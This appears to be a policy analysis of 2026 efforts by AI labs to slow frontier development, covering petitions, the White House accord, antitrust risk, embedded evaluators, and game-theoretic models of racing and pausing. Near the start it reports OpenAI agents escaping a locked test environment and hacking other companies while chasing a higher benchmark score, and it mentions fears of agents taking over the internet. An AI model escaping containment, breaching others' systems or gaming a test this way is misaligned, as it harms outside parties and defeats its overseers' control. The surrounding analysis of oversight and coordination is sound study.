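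The Act's duties still applied to Meta from August 2025. By refusing to sign, Meta gave up a convenient way to show regulators that it was complying and had to find another, so its refusal gave the companies that had signed little reason to withdraw. This is close to a legal version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, although the Act does not require one lab to pause when another lab's model fails a test.

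### From a petition to an accord

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The pause resembled the individual pause that Alaga and Schuett had proposed, but the other labs do not seem to have paused similar work in response.

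That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development, and wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet. He proposed that labs improve their models more slowly, without halting research or training, so that they had time to make the models safe and let outsiders confirm it.

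His plan had three parts. Each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees had, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other chiefs responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

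Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In an assurance game, restraint can spread this way once each party hears that the others are willing. But the two labs had promised to let outsiders observe them, and none of the four chiefs said how much his lab would slow down.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the AI chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring its models during training and use, having an internal team check the monitoring, hiring an outside auditor, and appointing an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

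The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But they set no limit on how fast they would improve their models and no penalty for a company that broke its word. By contrast, an insurer backed the nuclear operators' institute.

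Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Meta, which had rejected the European code, joined the accord. But the accord committed companies to much less than Amodei had proposed seventeen days earlier, and they could comply fully while still developing AI as fast as before.

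### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic went further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that makes AI more capable.

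The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of both measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities "by a median of only 2-3 days". Each two to three weeks that Anthropic delays training therefore postpones them by about one day. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, so the training run starts later but produces a better model.

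The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the group's model, provided a lab keeps to it as AI takes over more of the research. It delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waiting periods are more effective because they stop each new AI system from immediately helping to build the next.

Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

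All these figures are medians from wide ranges. The people who produced them also want a much longer slowdown, so they have some reason to emphasise how little the training delay achieves. But Lifland says the model slightly underestimates that delay, and he calls the 14-day wait worthwhile. The comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than either figure.

### The lead over China

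No Chinese lab joined the petition or the accord. Amodei accepts that this limits how far American companies can slow down. He argues that if they give up more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.

This limit is tight. Suppose Chinese labs are 93 days behind, which was Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model in early December, and improve as fast as American labs normally do. If the American labs stopped completely, they would lose their lead after 93 days. If they halved their speed, they would lose it after 186 days, having made 93 days' progress instead of 186. Either way, they would gain 93 days for safety work.

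Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown by American labs alone could not provide that much time unless their lead is far longer than estimated. But Chinese labs might slow down too if they had fewer new American models to learn from. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China.

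Chinese labs would have good reasons to refuse. A slowdown that kept every lab in its present position would keep them behind. Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China, so they would see their rivals as asking them to slow down while still limiting their access to the best chips. Many Chinese labs also give away their models' weights, which wins them customers abroad, and a safety agreement might require them to stop.

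According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei suggests starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, because he considers it the most feasible agreement. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

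Lifland goes further and wants American labs to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. If China still chose to race, the labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to keep their lead. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and would delay the benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

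The disagreement depends partly on how China's leaders would interpret a pause. If they also fear losing control of AI, a pause could reassure them, but if they care mainly about winning, they would use the time to catch up. Lifland's plan limits how far China could catch up because American labs would end the pause if the talks failed. But the labs would have lost part of their lead by then, and they would have to agree on when the talks had failed.

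### Officials, investors and the charge of a cartel

Trump signed the accord, but in November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His government fears that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, pointed out that labs do not need a law to slow down. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do it voluntarily and said that otherwise their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape rules for their own benefit.

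Sacks's challenge is a reasonable test of sincerity, and Anthropic's delay in November partly met it. But the challenge doesn't address the problem the petitioners described. A lab in an assurance game may sincerely want to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone.

Investors have a more direct interest in speed. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and buyers who pay that much expect rapid growth. Global markets fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay. OpenAI postponed its share sale, and Altman said the company could do the necessary safety work better while private.

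Some investors and officials also suspect that a joint slowdown would create a cartel of the leading labs. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that a slowdown arranged by those labs could lock in their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but said his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

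The strongest version of the charge holds even if everyone involved is sincere. If the leading labs all improved their models more slowly, each could spend less on research without losing customers to the others. Safety rules would cost a newcomer more in proportion to its revenue. If the government also restricted Chinese models, American businesses would lose a cheap alternative. The leading labs would profit from all of this even if the dangers turned out to be imaginary.

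The fall in share prices is weak evidence against the cartel charge. A successful cartel should increase its members' profits, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet sold shares to the public, and a slowdown would hurt many of their listed suppliers. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block Anthropic's own models, which is stronger evidence against the charge because a cartel would hardly request it.

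A private benefit would also make restraint more likely to last, as it did for the villagers of Törbel. But labs would then keep most firmly to the profitable parts, such as releasing fewer models, and might neglect costly safety work. If they slowed down without outside supervision, the public could end up with higher prices and little extra safety.

### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

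The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A lab that decides on its own to stop training has made no agreement, so it runs little legal risk. If several labs agree to stop, they are competitors agreeing to limit what they sell. Courts usually treat such agreements as illegal "per se", regardless of the reasons for them.

The labs might persuade a court to weigh the benefits of their pause, but safety would still be a difficult defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, because Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. Even so, a lab's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and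 damages of triple the proven loss.

He applies this reasoning to Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, while a contract between the labs is the riskiest version. A mutual auditor is easier to defend because each lab signs only with the auditor, but one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market. A statute requiring the pause would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

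Written commitments, duties to notify, compliance checks and penalties for defectors all help a moratorium last, but Felstead points out that they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied on press reports and the executives' public statements, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

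Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss some safety questions without breaking the law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

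The companies have a reasonable answer. The clearest promise two of them shared was to admit evaluators, and none had announced a limit on its products. American courts also require more than similar behaviour to prove a conspiracy. The weeks of private work could be harder to explain, depending on what the companies discussed. Whatever the outcome, the case makes it riskier for labs to give each other the public assurances they need to cooperate in an assurance game.

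*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead opposes any general exemption for AI labs, but wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright.

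An American waiver would not protect the labs in Europe. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and has since offered comparable protection only for sustainability standards agreed between competitors. A waiver also would not restrain a lab that refuses to take part, since it only permits the willing labs to cooperate. A law that set the same limits for everyone would solve both problems within the country that passed it, which is a strong reason to prefer a law to a waiver.

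### How far labs can check one another

A conditional promise is useful only if labs can find out whether the others are keeping theirs. Labs could inspect each other directly. Experts in the survey that Alaga and Schuett cite mildly supported this, averaging 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents who worked at leading labs averaged 1.2, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. But such inspections would expose commercial secrets and could look like collusion.

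Amodei's embedded evaluators avoid some of these difficulties. Anthropic promised them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Their job is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and to examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with its first evaluators.

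Rivals must trust the evaluators for this to work. Anthropic has suggested METR, but sceptics told Olson that the two organisations have too many financial and personal ties for competitors to accept METR. Many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff or use the labs' models for free. An evaluator chosen by a lab may worry about losing access, unlike a bank supervisor, who works for the state. Several people with connections in Washington told Axios that they were considering founding their own evaluation organisations.

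Some kinds of restraint are also easier for evaluators to verify than others. A large training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks, so somebody inside the company would probably notice if it started early. It is harder to tell whether researchers are using a new model to design its successor, because they might need only ordinary access to it. Evaluators would have to examine internal records of who used the model and for what. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, delaying large training runs is easier to verify but less effective than restricting the use of new models to design their successors.

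Even a thorough evaluator can't tell rivals everything, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed, so rivals would have to rely on the evaluator's conclusion that a lab had slowed down. That might be enough among a few American companies that all admitted the same evaluators. So far, though, only Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators employee-like access, and the White House accord requires only an outside auditor.

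Verification between countries has barely begun. The US government has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Either country could use it to warn the other after an accident, but not to confirm that the other's labs had slowed down.

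## Economic models of a lab that will not slow down

Nobody knows how a determined rival would respond if the leading AI labs slowed down, because none has yet slowed down much. Economists have tried to predict the response from the labs' incentives. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began this line of work in 2016 with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which developers neglect safety because finishing first is so valuable. Those developers choose only once, so none can respond when a rival slows down. Four papers from the second half of 2026 examine what changes when labs can watch each other, when more of them compete, and when a pause has to last for years.

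### Why a visible stop can end a race

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, but Amodei thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why coordination is hard.

In one economic model, two firms develop a dangerous technology at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Only the more advanced firm's progress creates this risk, which ends once both firms have stopped.

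If one firm has stopped, the other weighs the extra profit from going a little further against the chance that doing so causes the disaster. At some point, called the ceiling here, the danger outweighs the profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If both firms reach the ceiling and one stops, the other sees this and stops too, so both know that either can end the race by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race never goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no firm would gain by changing its own plan. They say the argument extends to more than two firms.

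This is more hopeful than cartel theory, where a member's restraint makes it more profitable for outsiders to carry on. But the ceiling is higher than it would be if the two firms decided together, because each ignores how its progress harms the other's profits.

The result also assumes that a firm that stops never restarts, but a real lab can. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume. A threat to resume could then prolong the race or lead both firms to stop earlier. A publication moratorium has the same weakness, because a group that is withholding results can publish them at any time.

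### Slow news and a rival that may never stop

A firm that stops is worse off until its rival notices, because its own technology stands still while the rival pulls ahead and the danger continues. If the detection lag is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. If the lag is short, each firm still prefers to stop second, so the race may run past the ceiling, but on average only by an amount roughly proportional to the lag.

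One of the paper's numerical examples suggests that slow news of a stop is rarely enough on its own to keep firms racing. If we take the example's unit of time to be a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25% a year, and racing leads to disaster after one year on average. With future profits discounted at 10% a year, stopping together is worth ten years of current profit to each firm, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 years. Because the difference is so large, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average.

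Doubts about the rival do much more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a reckless type that never stops, whatever it sees. The outcome then depends on trust, the odds each firm gives that the other is not reckless.

| Trust | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Low | No firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| Medium | Firms that are not reckless may all stop at once, or may never stop |
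| High | Stopping at once is possible, and two firms that are not reckless are unlikely to race forever |

When trust is high, the chance that two such firms race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds. This upper limit is 25% if the actual odds are twice the threshold, and 1% if they are ten times the threshold.

Faster detection can at first make it harder for two firms to stop, because it affects the two ways of stopping differently. Both firms can stop on an agreed date, but each is tempted to keep going until it has seen the other stop. Faster detection undermines this joint stop because a firm loses less by waiting. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection helps here because the other firm responds sooner. As detection improves, the joint stop can fail before stopping first becomes worthwhile.

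In the same example, suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is not reckless. They can still stop together if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. But faster detection is harmful in this way only when that chance is between about 7% and 12%, so the example gives little reason to avoid monitoring.

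Those chances are much lower than in the earlier example of labs guarding a secret, where a lab needed at least a 40% chance that all the others would stay silent. Here a small chance is enough because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. Fudenberg and Koh's trust zones apply to only two firms. With more firms, each has to worry about several possible reckless rivals, and one is enough to cause the disaster.

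### When danger makes labs slow down by themselves

The second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), allows firms to change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and it remains possible even if the firm pauses there. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research.

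Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's full-speed progress raises its own profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's full-speed progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Whether firms race or pace depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

Suppose *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10% and safety research moves at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. For simplicity, suppose also that the danger is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety research.

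If the danger is below 5% a year, the firms race. Pacing together would cost them 5% a year in profit growth, which is more than the danger costs them, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely. At 4% a year, the chance of disaster reaches one half in about 17 years. The firms accept that risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

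Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down if the other is determined to race. This is close to an assurance game.

Above 10%, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm on the safety line gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival always races, because the danger it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs would be 1% and 2%, because a firm that slowed down would lose much less growth.

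Pacing requires more of the leader than of the follower. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the leader slows down to the speed of safety research, its rival catches up, and the two then advance together. Amodei's plan is meant to avoid this by having American labs slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

Labs also have internal models that rivals can't see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. The model becomes public and starts to earn money only at deployment, so a lab that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Pacing fails at any delay if the danger is low, and can survive any delay if the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only up to a maximum delay. With a danger of 6% a year in the example above and profits discounted at 15% a year, this maximum is about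 26 months. If profits, dangers and discounting all moved ten times as fast, it would be only 2.6 months.

Faster detection always helps in this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*. Here a firm learns that its rival has sped up, so it has no reason to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, and neither firm suspects the other of being reckless. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could shorten the detection delay by tracking labs' internal models. An evaluator can report how capable a model is without revealing how the lab built it.

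### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the Texas A&M economist Gan (2026) calculates how much a month of delay must improve safety before a competing lab will accept the delay. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Suppose *N* labs compete and each causes an equal share of the total danger, meaning the sum of the monthly risks of disaster over the whole period. If a one-month delay by all the labs reduces this danger by *V*, the same delay by one lab alone reduces it by only *V*/*N*.

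The delay costs that lab something in two ways. Its profits arrive a month later, which costs it a fraction *r* of their value. It also becomes less likely to win the prize of commercial leadership. Gan writes *κ* for the advantage of arriving early, so that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e* to the power *κ*. When all the labs are level, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers this chance by about *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². If the prize makes up a share *π* of the whole industry's value, the lab loses a fraction *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of its own expected value. It will therefore accept the delay only if

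*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle that the month has to clear:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

A common rule delays every lab equally, so no lab's chance of winning changes. The labs together also count the whole reduction in danger. The hurdle is therefore only *r*.

Gan's main example has three labs, with *r* = 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. Discounting and the shared danger contribute 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% to the hurdle, and the prize contributes 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The hurdle is therefore about 8.3% a month, 33 times the 0.25% under a common rule. It rises with the number of labs, from 5.0% with two to 10.6% with four.

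In this example, the racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%.

These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The 8.3% therefore mostly follows from the assumption that labs race this hard in such a dangerous situation.

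If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the hurdle is 1.7%, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. If the chance is below about 12%, discounting and the shared danger would make labs race even harder than Gan assumes, and a prize isn't needed to explain it. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%, although the questions did not assume a race at full speed.

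### What one lab achieves by holding back

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to almost nothing, the level a common rule would set. The other two respond by cutting theirs a little, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

One lab's restraint therefore makes everyone safer, but it leaves that lab worse off. By Gan's formulas, the lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth despite the added safety. Each rival's expected payoff about doubles.

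*Racing to Ruin* gives a different answer from Gan's model because it assumes the danger depends only on the leading firm's progress. A visible stop at the ceiling therefore persuades an ordinary rival to stop completely, but achieves nothing against a reckless one. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own danger, so one lab's restraint helps even if the others continue. Each lab in that model also sets a single research share for the whole period, so it can't stop later when the danger grows.

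Gan's assumption seems to better fit the risk of losing control of an AI model, because each lab could lose control of its own. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in letting labs respond as events unfold.

The White House accord does not slow the race in Gan's model, because it sets no limit on speed and does not change the hurdle. Its audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would also race faster. That is a slightly larger reduction than one lab achieves by almost stopping. But the accord does not require labs to spend a set amount on safety, and Gan does not measure how well its audits would work.

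### If every lab published everything

One of Gan's results is an argument against secrecy. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would have the same knowledge and none could get ahead, so racing would bring no reward.

Publication would also make each lab consider the whole danger. When a lab does a little more research, it moves the shared frontier 1/*N* as far as all the labs would together. The added danger and the time saved both shrink by this factor, so the factor cancels out and the hurdle falls to *r*. The labs would slow to the pace of a common rule without agreeing on any limit. If the labs instead kept their findings private and the prize no longer depended on speed, the hurdle would fall only to *Nr*.

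Gan treats this as an ideal case and gives several reasons why real publication would fall short. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until then. Research that stays private gives labs a reason to race again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, so limiting publication to domestic labs would require a way to keep them out.

Full publication can also collapse if one lab refuses to take part. A lab that read everyone else's findings and kept its own private would gain a lead and could win the market, so the others would have a reason to stop publishing. This temptation is the reverse of the one in 1939, which was to publish while others stayed silent.

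The argument applies only when the danger comes from how fast labs develop AI. In Gan's analysis, the catastrophe is a loss of control over a model, and publishing a finding does harm only by speeding up development. Szilard's neutron measurements and the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 were dangerous because of what others could do with them. A training method that makes models more capable raises both concerns. Publishing it might calm the race among the leading labs, but it would also help everyone else catch up.

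### Why a long pause gets harder to keep

Labs and countries that pause usually keep buying chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how this affects an agreement between two rival countries, a leader and a follower. The question applies to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause development from 2035 to 2040.

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. At first, 81% of its progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, so it slows down as it gets closer and has less to pick up. A leader may therefore be able to stop for longer than the length of its lead. If the same two-to-one ratio applied to the 93-day lead over Chinese labs, American labs could stop for about six months. But the ratio is an assumption, because Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures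 Project's scenario and inferred the 81% from them.

While both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a breach and respond.

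Inspections can deter a breach if they are likely enough to find it in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and 1.0 if the other finds out in time and resumes. Let *m* be the rate at which inspections uncover a breach, per month, and *w* the number of months available to catch it. The breach escapes detection with probability *e* to the power −*mw*, so keeping the pause pays if

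2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2*e*^(−*mw*), that is, if *mw* ≥ 0.383.

At that level, inspectors catch only 32% of breaches in time, but that is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Inspections cost each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* can be at most 0.056. The countries therefore need at least 6.9 months to catch a breach. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9, and the agreement is then no longer worth its cost.

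| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| The response to a breach takes two months | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to keep. With half-price inspections, the agreement does not fail at month 31.8, because Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months. From month 31.8 on, the countries would resume on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

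The months depend heavily on the payoffs, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values each country places on survival and control. The payoffs also imply a much milder danger than the scenario does. With the scenario's own risks, a race at the start of the pause would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach by racing, and the follower would know it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the leader's threat to race believable, but the agreement would hold only until month 10.4.

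In Gan's model, more danger can make restraint harder to enforce, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it favours pacing. The results differ because Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which only the threat of a response keeps each country in the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's firms slow down without such a threat once the danger is high enough.

*Racing to Ruin* includes another exception. If some danger remained after both firms stopped, a higher level of it would prolong the race, because the firms would have less of a future to protect. They would stop only if going further made the danger grow fast enough.

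In Gan's model, the time available to catch a breach shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep that time constant. Inspectors under Plan A would already count chips and audit data centres, so they could also check a freeze, at least for the chips each country had declared.
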